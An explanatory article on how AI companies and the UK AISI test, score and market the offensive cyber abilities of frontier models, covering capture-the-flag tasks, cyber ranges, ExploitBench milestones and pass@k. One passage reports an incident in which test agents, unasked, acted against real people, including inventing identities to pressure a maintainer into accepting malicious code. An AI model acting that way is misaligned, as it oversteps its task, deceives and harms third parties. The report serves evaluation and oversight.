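# How AI companies assess and describe the offensive cyber ability of their models

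## What is offensive cyber ability, and how is an AI model tested for it?

Offensive cyber ability is an AI model's ability to find weaknesses in computer systems and use them to break in. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies test their new models for it and report the results in a system card, which describes how a model did on safety and capability tests at release. A few outside bodies also run their own tests, including the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation founded in 2023. Much of what outsiders can learn about this kind of testing comes from AISI, because it has written a good deal about its methods.

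A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in how someone has configured it, that lets a person do something they should not be able to do. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers don't know about and for which no fix exists yet. An exploit is a working program or procedure that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control. Many flaws never give anyone access, so a model that correctly identifies a bad line of code has not shown that it can break into a system.

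A language model by itself only produces text. To act on a computer, it needs a scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. The model can then run a command, read the output and choose what to try next. Engineers call the model and scaffold together an agent. Testers also set a token budget, a cap on how much text the model may read and write in one attempt (a token is a word or a piece of one). The cap has been as high as 100 million tokens for AISI's simulated networks.

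Companies normally release a model with safeguards: training to refuse dangerous requests, classifiers that detect and block them, and rules about who gets access. Testers often switch some of these off to measure what the model can do, rather than what a member of the public could get it to do. Readers can easily miss that the results were obtained this way. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), for instance, warns in its abstract that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards engaged.

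### From quiz questions to real software

The easiest test to run is a set of questions about computer security, either multiple choice or open-ended. Models are easy to compare because they all get the same questions, and a computer can do most of the marking. A model that scores very badly probably lacks the knowledge to be much use to an attacker, but one that scores well may still be unable to carry out an attack. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon belong, describes two ways such tests become less useful over time. One is contamination, when the answers or close variants of them appear in a model's training data. The other is saturation, when the top models all score so high that the test can no longer distinguish between them.

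In a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, the model connects to a vulnerable server, finds a hidden string of text called the flag, and scores by returning it (Ghanem, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, 2025). Grading means comparing two strings, so it is practical to run hundreds of attempts. AISI sorts its tasks by the experience a person would need. The scale in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* has four levels, from novice to expert. Apprentice tasks, which fall between those two, suit someone with less than a year of experience, while expert tasks typically require more than ten years.

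People also play these puzzles competitively and publish their solutions. This gives testers a human baseline, such as how long the first team took, but the solutions may end up in a model's training data. AISI uses some public puzzles, but it commissioned its own tasks first because it thought it understood the risks it wanted to model better than any competition's organisers did. Ghanem's larger complaint was that the puzzles are unrealistic. A CTF usually runs on a few Linux machines that can all connect to one another, with hardly any red herrings and nobody watching for intruders. Real intrusion involves a lot of tedious looking around, which puzzle designers leave out because it would bore players, and Ghanem thought this tedious work was probably among the bottlenecks most worth measuring. The Forum also objects that testers tell the model exactly what to attack, and knowing that a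 way in exists is itself a considerable hint.

A somewhat wider test starts from a publicly known flaw. The model is given the unrepaired software, often with a description of the flaw, and must write a working exploit. CVE-Bench, which OpenAI cites, and CyberGym, which Anthropic cites, are benchmarks of this kind. They use real software, and real attackers also exploit known flaws, since many organisations are slow to install fixes. However, someone else has already found the flaw, and the write-up may be in the model's training data, in which case a success is partly due to memory.

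Testers use cyber ranges to measure whether a model can sustain an attack across many machines, which none of the tests above requires. AISI describes its ranges as simulated networks, built by experts, with a chain of vulnerabilities that begins after the attacker has gained a foothold. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network and takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. An agent has to explore, back out of dead ends, and apply what it learns in one part of the network to another. Testers can count the steps it completes, so they can measure its progress even when the attempt fails.

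Ranges have mostly been easier than real networks. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, its ranges in April 2026 had no active defenders, no defensive tools, and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. When a model first completed The Last Ones, AISI concluded only that it could attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access. Failures also need careful interpretation. The same model did not complete a second range, built around industrial equipment, but it got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so AISI learned little about how it would handle the industrial part.

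The broadest tests give the model real software or hardware and a security objective, without planting anything for it to find. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a firm that evaluates AI models, reports a test of this kind along with two narrower ones, a set of 22 well-scoped tasks and a suite of full attack workflows. The same model solved 20 of the 22 scoped tasks at least once but none of the hardest challenges on real systems, which is a good reason to check which test produced a score before being impressed by it. Open-ended tests provide the most direct evidence that a model can discover zero-days, but their results are hard to interpret. Nobody knows how many flaws a given program contains, so a model that finds nothing may have missed one or may have had none within reach. Someone competent also has to check every flaw the model reports.

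All of these tests measure what the model can do alone. Some of the worry about AI and hacking is that a model might help people with little skill. The obvious way to test this is a controlled trial in which one group attempts a task with the model and another uses, say, a search engine. Security experts also probe models by hand. At AISI, a specialist may give a model a hard task and see how much hinting it needs to finish. Ghanem acknowledged that this gives an impression rather than a measurement, but a few days of it can reveal things that no ready-made test covers.

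### How testing moved from chat to networks

AISI began testing models in November 2023, when many evaluations consisted of graded questions and answers. It did some probing by chat but moved early to CTFs. Ghanem said this was partly because companies often gave AISI only a short time with a model before release, and it needed tests that could be graded automatically. In late 2023, models completed apprentice-level tasks less than 9% of the time, which is low by current standards.

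By February 2025, according to Ghanem, AISI was building cyber ranges from scratch. Commercial ranges were meant for training people or evaluating older kinds of AI, and the engineers who could build better ones were mostly busy defending real networks, which Ghanem thought was probably the right use of their skills. Later that year, AISI tested the first model able to complete an expert-level task. Models still had difficulty with ranges. On one with nine flags, they were increasingly capturing the easiest of the first three but seldom the other two.

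After the first complete run of The Last Ones in April 2026, AISI wrote that environments without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the strongest models. It built harder ones in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two models had beaten the hardest of these, a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route in. Attacking such a network is closer to open-ended work than The Last Ones was, because the testers do not know in advance which route, if any, will succeed.

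### Why one skill serves both sides

Finding flaws in a product takes much the same work whether the goal is to fix them or to exploit them. Security specialists call such abilities dual-use. It would also be hard to build a strong general model without them. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks that cyber ability is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomous work.

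A company can advertise its models' offensive cyber ability and warn of it at the same time. In August 2026 OpenAI offered vetted defenders a version of its GPT-5.6 Sol model that refuses fewer security requests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) noted that this came days after the company had delayed another model, Astra, over its hacking ability. The offer met a real need, because defenders had been complaining of high refusal rates. Axios wrote that Astra had reached critical hacking abilities, but OpenAI had said more cautiously that, on preliminary tests, it could not rule out the "Critical" level of its safety framework. OpenAI may well have been sincere in both the offer and the warning, but customers can also learn from a warning based on high test scores that a model is capable.

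AI may not help attackers and defenders equally. Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, said in November that AI was helping people find and fix vulnerabilities faster than ever, and that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand in a month. He also warned that attackers could now exploit long-tolerated flaws on a scale once unimaginable, as Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). Horne's colleague Dave Chismon thinks attackers benefit more for now, because defenders cannot yet use AI as freely.

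### Ability, propensity and risk

Ability is what a model can do when someone directs it, propensity is what it does unasked, and risk is the harm that may follow and how likely it is. Almost every test described so far measures ability, and a high score on a cyber range is not by itself evidence of propensity or risk.

AISI came upon the difference by accident in July 2026. It had tested agents on a challenge on its cyber ranges, in 122 runs across seven models. The companies' cyber classifiers were off, and the agents had internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 actions that agents took against real people and organisations in ten of those runs, without being asked to. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented identities to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer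 refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

Ten in 122 is not a reliable estimate of how often agents misbehave. Seventeen of the 19 actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, which accounted for 43 of the runs. Later agents also picked up accounts and files that an earlier one had left for them, so the runs were not independent. In some cases a faulty prompt implied that the task had no legitimate solution, although AISI saw the same conduct where the instructions were sound. AISI also could not tell when, if ever, the agent recognised that these were real people and not part of a fictional test. The episode does show that a model can do such things without direction, which a count of captured flags would not have revealed. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it resumed most of its evaluations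 around the start of October, with tighter internet controls and live monitoring. AISI has since published a test that measures propensity directly by looking for unsanctioned attacks inside a simulation.

Risk also depends on factors outside the model: who has access, what they want, and how well their targets keep up with patches. Software makers issued patches at record rates in the summer of 2026, but no comparable rise in attacks had appeared by late September, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). Two months later, the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency attributed this to attackers combining widely available hacking frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access, more than to any new ability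 in leading models. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new. AISI estimated in the summer of 2026 that open models trail the best closed ones on cyber tasks by four to seven months. Harm can therefore grow as existing abilities become cheaper, even when the best models have not improved.

Even so, companies mostly define their danger levels by ability. The Forum's explanation is that a threshold based on risk would measure the right thing but would require estimates of future harm that nobody can yet make reliably.

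## What does a company assert when it calls a model state of the art?

"State of the art" literally means that nothing better exists, but companies use it and similar phrases to make at least five claims that need quite different evidence. OpenAI made all five about one model, GPT-6 Astra, between 7 August and 3 September 2026.

### Five claims about one model

OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists cybersecurity among six fields in which the model is "state-of-the-art". Here the phrase has its ordinary meaning, a better result than anyone else's. The obvious way to support that claim is to run every serious rival on the same version of the same test, under similar conditions. OpenAI's table of cyber results covers five tests, and Astra has the highest score on each. But the only rivals with scores are Anthropic's models, which appear in three of the five rows. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash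 has a column but no cyber scores. OpenAI therefore showed that Astra beat some Anthropic models on three tests, which falls well short of showing that it led in cybersecurity, although it may well have.

A company can more easily establish that a model is its own best than that it is state of the art. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed". This compares Astra only with OpenAI's own earlier releases, and "broadly deployed" allows for a stronger model that the company has kept to itself. Nothing a rival does can make such a claim false. On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 introduced them as two configurations of its "latest and most capable" language model, and that description was still true after Astra came out two days later.

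OpenAI also described Astra as "a significant step up in cyber capabilities". To support that claim, it needed to run the old and new models on the same test with the same limits, which is difficult. One of its tests uses 20 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra scored 39.0% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 5.5%, about a sevenfold gain. However, according to a footnote on the launch page, Sol kept reaching the test's cap of 300 turns, and it scored 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. A fairer estimate of the gain is therefore perhaps a little over threefold, which is still large. Irregular also found a large gain in its tests of real systems, where Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34.

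A company can claim that a model has crossed a threshold without comparing it with other models, but it needs a definition written in advance and evidence for each part of it. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the "Critical" level of its safety framework, which means roughly that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's experts had tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it compromised both. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that Irregular saw Astra exploit unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Deciding whether these results were enough to meet the "many" in the definition took judgement. Setting the threshold takes judgement too because, as the Frontier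 Model Forum points out, what counts as an advanced ability today may become ordinary defensive practice.

The first of the five claims was the weakest. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level. This claim describes the evidence more than the model. To make it, OpenAI needed only preliminary results high enough to leave the question open, and it had a few days of internal evaluations and some expert assessments. A company with poor tests may reach this point sooner than one with good tests, because once a model gets nearly full marks on every test, the company has no test left that could show the model falls short. Readers had no good grounds at the time to take the August statement as an announcement that Astra had reached the Critical level, though that turned out to be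 right 25 days later.

### What other companies wrote

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that AI models can now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. The natural evidence for this claim would be a trial in which skilled people attempt the same tasks in the same time. Anthropic instead cited thousands of serious flaws that the model had found in real software, some of which had survived decades of human review. These findings are impressive, but they do not show how a skilled person would have done with the same code and a few weeks to work on it.

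The same announcement compared Mythos Preview's cyber skills on benchmarks with those of Anthropic's next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also claimed the highest scores of any model yet developed, but those were for software coding. A hurried reader could confuse the two claims and wrongly conclude that Anthropic had published a cyber comparison with its rivals. Six weeks later, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) called the model's exploit-writing "a step-change over previous frontier models". That wording is broader because other companies also make frontier models.

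By November Anthropic's wording had become more modest. Its product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, describes the model as "our most capable model for cybersecurity and life sciences research", which compares it only with Anthropic's own models. A table further down the page compares it with rivals, but the column for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has no score for either of the two cyber tests, so the table doesn't show whether Google is ahead or behind in cyber.

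Earlier in the year, Google also claimed only that a model was its own best. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) calls the model "Google's most advanced model for complex tasks" as of the card's publication date. Including a date in the claim is good practice. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks company documents, reports in its summary, also titled *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, that the model reached the "alert threshold" for cyber ability in Google's safety framework but not the critical level. "Reached a threshold" may therefore mean only that a model has set off an early warning.

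A general claim that a model is state of the art may not apply to hacking. In its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), xAI credited Grok 4 with "new state-of-the-art performance" on academic and industry benchmarks. It also called the model's cyber knowledge and exploitation skills "a significant step up from prior models", but rated its ability to carry out a whole attack below that of a human professional. With safeguards removed, Grok 4 solved 43% of CyBench, a set of 40 CTF-style tasks. The company's three statements can all be true, but a buyer who had seen only the first might have expected Grok 4 to be much better at hacking.

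### What a reader needs in order to check a claim

To check a company's claim of a record score, an outsider has to know which test and version the company used, which rival models it included, and when it compared them. They also need to know the scaffold, the number of attempts, the token budget, whether safeguards were on, and which customers can get the model in the form tested.

Several of these details, including the version of the test, can completely change how scores compare. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5% on ExploitGym, a benchmark of exploit-writing, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. In September, OpenAI reported 30.3% for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.4% for Astra. The September runs used an updated version of the test that keeps the model offline and stops it from installing software, and OpenAI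 had lifted the usual six-hour limit. GPT-5.5-Cyber was also a specialised model. Any of these differences could explain why Sol scored lower than GPT-5.5-Cyber and Astra only slightly higher, but a reader who has only the percentages cannot tell whether they do.

The name of the test also matters because it identifies the skill being measured. In July, Anthropic found that its cheaper Opus 5 was nearly as good as Mythos 5 at spotting flaws but well behind at turning them into exploits, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs*. Whether Opus 5 was close to the best cyber model of that month therefore depends on whether the claim is about finding flaws or exploiting them.

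Extra attempts and scaffolding raise scores more predictably. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. For the browser and operating-system tests, OpenAI let Astra run up to 64 subordinate agents at once. A customer with one agent and a modest budget should not expect the same results.

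Here is the checklist for two prominent scores, one from each company's launch.

| What to look for | GPT-6 Astra: 100% on ExploitBench | Claude Mythos 5.2: 76.3% on CyScenarioBench |
|---|---|---|
| Test and version | 41 known flaws in V8; slightly updated scoring | Long attack tasks; a different set for each company |
| Rivals | Claude Opus 5, 70%; no score for Fable 5.1 or Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-6 Cyber, 61%; no score for Gemini 4 Carbon |
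| Date | 3 September 2026 | 9 November 2026 |
| Scaffold | OpenAI's own infrastructure, with little detail | Page refers readers to the system card |
| Attempts | Five per flaw, with the results pooled | Page refers readers to the system card |
| Token budget | Unstated; full marks even at the lowest reasoning effort | Highest available effort; no cap on the page |
| Safeguards | Off | Fewer than in the public version, Fable 5.2 |
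| Who gets this configuration | A small group of testers at first, then vetted defenders | Vetted organisations |

The most damaging entry in the table is the one about different task sets. Anthropic's page puts Mythos 5.2 about 15 points ahead of OpenAI's model, but according to a footnote, each company's scores come from unique tasks. If OpenAI's tasks were harder, that could explain some or all of the gap. The comparison with Anthropic's own Opus 5.5, which scored 67.6% without safeguards, is presumably more reliable.

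OpenAI suspects that the perfect ExploitBench score is inflated, because Astra's training data may have included some of these old flaws. It therefore built the test on 20 recent flaws. The configuration is also a little unclear. On 1 September OpenAI said Astra's results reflected Daybreak Blue, its access tier for vetted defenders, but according to the launch page, Astra ran without production safeguards. If Daybreak Blue keeps some of those safeguards, these are different configurations.

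### One model, two products

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable's classifiers block exploit-writing and penetration testing (attacking a system, normally with the owner's permission, to find its weak points), and that an older model, Opus 4.8, answers blocked cyber requests instead.

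A security engineer who asks Mythos for a working exploit gets the model that scored 76.3%, while one who asks Fable gets at most the help that Opus 4.8 can and will provide. That is unlikely to be much. When Anthropic introduced this arrangement in June, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete such requests. Users who want help with a chemistry dataset may notice no difference between Mythos and Fable. On a benchmark of scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards were triggered.

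Anthropic published only the Mythos score for the cyber tests. A score for Fable would mostly have measured the classifiers. The company's advertising makes the same division, which seems fair. On the public model's page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic claims "a new bar in coding, finance, and the sciences" and leaves cybersecurity to the Mythos page.

OpenAI faced the same problem when it put Anthropic's models in its September table. For ExploitGym, it used Mythos's scores for Fable and disclosed this in a footnote. Patience (2026) complained in *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI had buried this detail, which a buyer comparing products would want to know. But as a comparison of ability, the choice was generous to Anthropic, because the public Fable blocks exploit-writing and would presumably have scored close to zero.

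What users can get from a model may also change while its ability stays the same. In June, Anthropic's Dianne Penn told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and expected to block fewer harmless requests over time. Pogorelec reports that in early testing Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cyber requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic maintains that the safeguards are as robust as before. The company has also widened access to the less restricted model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced in August that Mythos 5 was available inside Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code for flaws. Enterprise customers can now use Mythos 5.2 there without joining the vetting programme, although using the model through a code scanner is much more limited than using it freely.

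Other companies divide their models in similar ways. The standard version of Astra refuses to write even a demonstration exploit, and Google offers a cyber variant of Gemini 3.8 Flash only to vetted defenders. Patience concludes that the versions businesses can buy off the shelf do somewhat less than the companies know their models can do.

Which score matters depends on what the reader wants to know. The score without safeguards is relevant to someone asking what would happen if the safeguards failed or someone stole the model. A company choosing a tool for its security team needs the score of the version it can buy, but launch pages often leave out that score.

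### How long a claimed lead lasts

Claims of leadership in 2026 went out of date within weeks or months. In June, Anthropic described Fable 5 as state of the art on nearly all the benchmarks it had tested. By the end of the month, OpenAI had released GPT-5.5-Cyber and put it ahead of Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5, on CyberGym. According to VPN Central's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.5-Cyber to Help Defenders Find and Patch Vulnerabilities Faster*, OpenAI called the result the highest single-model score on CyberGym that it had measured. This claim excludes systems that combine several models and scores measured by others.

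| Date in 2026 | Company and model | What it claimed | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | A "leap" in cyber skills, past all but the most skilled humans | Its own Opus 4.6 |
| 9 June | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 | State of the art on nearly all tested benchmarks | AI models in general |
| June | OpenAI, GPT-5.5-Cyber | 85.6% on CyberGym | Mythos 5, 83.8% |
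| 3 September | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | State of the art in cybersecurity, among other fields | Anthropic models, on three of five tests |
| 9 November | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.2 | 76.3% on CyScenarioBench | GPT-6 Cyber, 61%, on different tasks |

The longest gap between two entries is under three months, so an undated claim is close to useless. The tests change as well. Anthropic and OpenAI both cited CyberGym in the spring and early summer, OpenAI led with ExploitBench in September, and Anthropic's November table includes CyScenarioBench and an in-house test called CVE Rediscovery. Companies can have good reasons to change tests. OpenAI, for instance, retired CVE-Bench and its internal CTF tasks because its models had saturated them. But each company also chooses which results to publish at launch, and these two launch tables don't show whether Mythos 5.2 would beat Astra on ExploitGym.

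### Are alarming claims a form of marketing?

A warning about a model can advertise its ability and also justify restricting access to it. Restricting access makes the model more desirable and leaves fewer people able to check what it can do. When Mythos 5 came out, *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, recalled months of headlines that had "teased" a model with extraordinary abilities. Once participants in the restricted release of Mythos Preview had used up their free credits, Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, roughly three times what it later charged for Mythos 5.2. Patience regards companies' own benchmark tables as "marketing collateral first and comparison tools second".

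The companies reply that defenders need the warning. OpenAI said it made the August statement to be transparent with the public and the security community, and it has separately urged every organisation to make cyber defence an immediate priority for its leaders. Anthropic expects that developers who care less about safety will soon have models like Mythos Preview, so it argues that the people who maintain important software should get to use one first. It gave access to its launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations.

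Both companies also gave something up, which is some evidence that they believed their claims. Anthropic held its best model back from general sale, and OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks. Anthropic's promise of up to $100 million in usage credits is weaker evidence, because credits for its own product cost it less than their face value and may win it customers. It also donated $4 million in cash to open-source security groups.

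The reply works better for some disclosures than for others. When Anthropic reports a flaw to the software's maintainers, they can fix it whatever Anthropic's motives were. OpenAI's August statement gave defenders 27 days' notice that a more capable model was coming, but it named no test and included no score, so they could do little except work faster. The phrase "state of the art" seems to give defenders no help at all.

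A claim can be good publicity and also true. In June 2026, researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, reviewed the public evidence on whether Anthropic had overhyped the Mythos models. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, they judged the improvement in exploit-writing to be real and large. They could not tell how much better the models had become at finding flaws in real software, because spending on the search for flaws had also risen sharply.

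## How is one cyber test scored?

Testers score most cyber tests by checking whether the model reached the goal, how far it got through a ranked series of milestones, or how many steps of an attack it completed. They usually run the test several times, so they also have to decide whether to report the average score or the best one. Launch pages often omit these choices, which can change a score by thirty points or more.

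### Flags, subtasks and steps

The strictest scoring rule gives credit only for reaching the goal. On ExploitGym, a model must run unauthorised code on the target and retrieve a flag, and OpenAI notes that partial progress earns nothing. SRE-Bench sets six objectives per task, and a model that meets only five fails. These scores are easy to understand because nobody has to decide how much credit partial progress deserves.

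All-or-nothing scoring treats all failures the same. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a puzzle in which Amazon's model identified the flaw but never built a working exploit. Under an all-or-nothing rule, it gets the same zero as a model that understood nothing. CyBench, the set of 40 puzzles that xAI also used, lets testers split a puzzle into subtasks, and Nova got two of four right on one puzzle whose flag it never retrieved. However, the subtasks also give the model some help in solving the puzzle.

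On a cyber range, testers can count how many steps of the attack path a model completes. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, reached step 17 of 32 on average on a range called The Last Ones and finished it in one of ten attempts. The other nine attempts must therefore have averaged a little over 15 steps, so readers need both numbers to see that the model could finish but typically got less than halfway. The average also treats every step as equally hard. If one difficult step stops most runs, the average mostly reflects where that step falls on the path.

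A few tests use other units. Anthropic's SCONE-bench scores a model by how much money it steals, in simulation, from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. Cheng and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could take $35 million from a set of 12 contracts, compared with about $20 million for the next-best model. They attribute most of the difference to Mythos Preview being the only model that exploited all 12. With so few contracts, a single valuable one can determine the result.

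### The ExploitBench ladder

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) is designed to measure how far a model gets before it fails. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, with V8's normal defences switched on. The model receives a vulnerable copy of the software, the repair that fixed the flaw and a short description of the flaw, and has to write an exploit. This is difficult even with the repair, and Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for one of these flaws.

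The benchmark has 16 milestones, which Lee and Brumley group into five rungs. Each model had three runs at each of the 41 flaws. For each rung, the table shows the number of flaws on which a model reached at least one milestone.

| Rung, from lowest to highest | Milestones | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the code that the repair changed | 2 | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 |
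| Triggers the flaw, for example with a crash | 3 | 37 | 27 | 23 | 24 |
| Gains some control of memory inside V8's sandbox | 4 | 35 | 13 | 16 | 12 |
| Gains some access to memory outside the sandbox | 5 | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes control of the program | 2 | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last milestone is full code execution, when the program runs whatever code the attacker chooses. Mythos Preview achieved it on 18 flaws and the other three models on none. An all-or-nothing test would have recorded only those results, but the milestones also show that the other three triggered more than half of the flaws and mostly stopped at the sandbox, the barrier that keeps a flaw in V8 from giving access to the rest of the process. The first milestone is nearly useless for comparing models, because the repair shows any model that reads it where the flaw is. Lee and Brumley treat that milestone as a minimum.

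The milestones are not equally hard, but a score that counts them gives the early ones as much credit as the late ones. In runs where Mythos Preview reached the final milestone, it typically had control of memory inside the sandbox by about turn 60 (a turn is one round of reasoning and one use of a tool) but did not finish until between turns 110 and 200. A model that triggered every flaw in every way the benchmark checks, but got no further, would reach 5 of the 16 milestones and score 31%. UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3 a score of 32%, and it never achieved full code execution. A percentage on ExploitBench is therefore not the share of flaws that a model can exploit.

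The score also depends on how the scorer combines the runs. Suppose a model makes three runs at one flaw and reaches 5, 5 and 9 milestones, and the 9 include all those reached in the other two runs. The public leaderboard, which Epoch AI uses for its chart, has a measure that averages the runs, which gives the model 40%. Lee and Brumley's main measure counts every milestone the model reached in any run, which gives 56%. A scorer who counted only full code execution would give it zero.

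OpenAI pools five runs and gives the model 100% for a flaw if any one of them achieves full code execution. In Lee and Brumley's set-up, a run ends as soon as the model achieves this, so without the rule, a model that got there quickly could lose marks for lesser milestones it had no need to demonstrate.

OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra has two rows named ExploitBench that seem to be scored differently. GPT-5.6 Sol's 78.5% on 41 older flaws includes partial credit and pools several runs. Its 5.5% on 20 recent flaws appears to count only full code execution. It also looks like an average over runs, because 5.5% of 20 flaws is 1.1. Sol's lower score on the recent flaws is therefore probably due partly to stricter scoring and only partly to the flaws being new.

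Lee and Brumley gave every model the same plain scaffold and stopped each run at 300 turns. They also tried a scaffold that sent reminders, for instance when a model was about to stop early. With reminders, GPT-5.5 reached the third rung on 22 flaws instead of 13, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8. They left these runs out of their main results because the scores would partly measure how well each model responds to reminders.

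### The average run and the best run

The success rate is the share of attempts that reach the goal, averaged over tasks and runs. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, so pass@1 equals the success rate.

A tester could measure pass@5 by making five attempts and seeing whether any of them worked. With more runs than that, there is a better way, which uses all of them. If c of n runs succeeded, the estimate is:

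pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The top of the fraction counts the groups of k runs that contain only failures, and the bottom counts all groups of k runs. Subtracting the fraction from one gives the share of groups with at least one success.

If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 runs, seven of the ten runs are failures, so pass@1 is 1 − 7/10, or 30%. There are 252 ways to choose five of those runs, and 21 of them include no successes, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. A company could truthfully report either number. The formula gives 100% for pass@8, because the model failed only seven times and any eight of the runs must include a success. This result comes from having only ten runs, and the model could still fail eight new runs in a row.

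Which number is more useful depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. An attacker working on a copy of the software on their own computer can retry many times, so pass@5 or even pass@50 is realistic. On a live network, a failed attempt may alert the defenders. Cheng and colleagues point out that a real exploit may get only one attempt, which makes reliability very valuable.

Published results show the same gap. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 59% and solved 9 of the 10 scenarios at least once, while GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 27% and solved 6. Astra's average success rate was more than twice Sol's, but it solved only 50% more scenarios. Irregular's article doesn't give the number of attempts per scenario, which matters because extra attempts can raise the number of scenarios solved at least once but never lower it.

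Comparing the two measures can also show why a model fails. On SRE-Bench, OpenAI reports that Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If Sol had had a 55.9% chance on every task, four independent attempts would have solved about 96% of them. The actual figure is far lower, so Sol must have been almost unable to solve a large share of the tasks, perhaps 30%. Astra rose from 88.0% to 99.2%, so most of its failures in one attempt were on tasks it could solve if it tried again.

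Mythos Preview's ExploitBench score also takes the best of three runs on each flaw, and by that count it fully exploited 18 of 41 flaws (44%). On the median flaw among those 18, it succeeded in two of the three runs, so its average success rate per run was probably closer to 30% than 44%. When Cheng and colleagues added the three runs that included reminders, making the score a best of six, the count rose to 21.

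Labels don't always make clear which measure is being reported. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of web applications and simulated company networks, reports both a "Pass@3 (Avg.)" and a "Pass@3 (Max)". The first appears to be an average over three runs, which by the usual definition is a success rate, not pass@3. A figure can also be the best of several scores without being labelled that way. OpenAI's launch table gives each model's highest score at any level of reasoning effort, and Krishna and colleagues give the highest score from any of Nova's modes in their knowledge tests.

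### How much can a few runs show?

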